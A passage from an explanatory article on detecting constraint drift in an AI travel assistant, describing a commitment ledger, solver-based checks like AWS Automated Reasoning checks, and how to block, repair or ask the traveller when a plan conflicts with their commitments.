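$\mathcal{V}_t$ is empty, although no choice of flight can make the plan satisfy the ledger's constraints. Kawada's existing drift check would detect the conflict because it tests the whole ledger together with the answer. To find the cause too, the software could keep the hotel price fixed and look for a minimal set of ledger constraints that together conflict with it. Here, that set contains both $c_1$ and $c_2$.

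Kawada suggests $\mathcal{V}_t$ for future work but did not test it, so it is unknown whether naming the violated constraints would improve on the generic message. After that message, models corrected only 4 to 33% of turns with drift. In Kruthof's experiment, naming broken constraints clearly helped one model but not the others.

### Blocking, repairing or asking

Amazon's cloud service offers a check that compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written rules. Several language models translate the question and answer into formulas, and a solver then tests them against the rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* recommends a different response to each result:

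| Result | What it means | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The rules prove the translated claims | Send the answer |
| Invalid | The claims contradict the rules | Withhold the answer, then rewrite or block it |
| Satisfiable | The claims are true only under some conditions | Add the missing information, ask the user or include a caveat |
| Impossible | The premises conflict with each other or with the rules | Look for contradictory input or a faulty rule |
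| Ambiguous translation | The translations disagree too much | Ask the user or clarify the definitions |

A "valid" result covers only the parts of a statement that the software translated into formulas. AWS gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". The check might return "valid" for this if the formulas can't express that the note is fake. The software lists untranslated parts separately, and developers should treat them as a warning.

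A commitment ledger could replace the company rules, but the software would also have to check what the assistant was about to do. If the assistant has only drafted a suggestion for a Sunday flight, the software can withhold the draft and request another, provided the solver finds that an acceptable flight exists. If the assistant is about to buy the ticket, the software should first block the purchase.

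If no plan satisfies the ledger, more retries won't help. The assistant should show the traveller the conflicting commitments and ask which one to change. It could say that direct flights and the €250 hotel together exceed the budget, then offer a cheaper hotel or ask whether a connecting flight is acceptable. The assistant can replace the hotel because the assistant proposed it, but only the traveller can release the budget and direct-flight constraints.

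Repair can also come too late. If the assistant has already bought the Sunday ticket, correcting the itinerary won't cancel it. The assistant should tell the traveller what it bought and what cancelling would cost, and ask before making another purchase.
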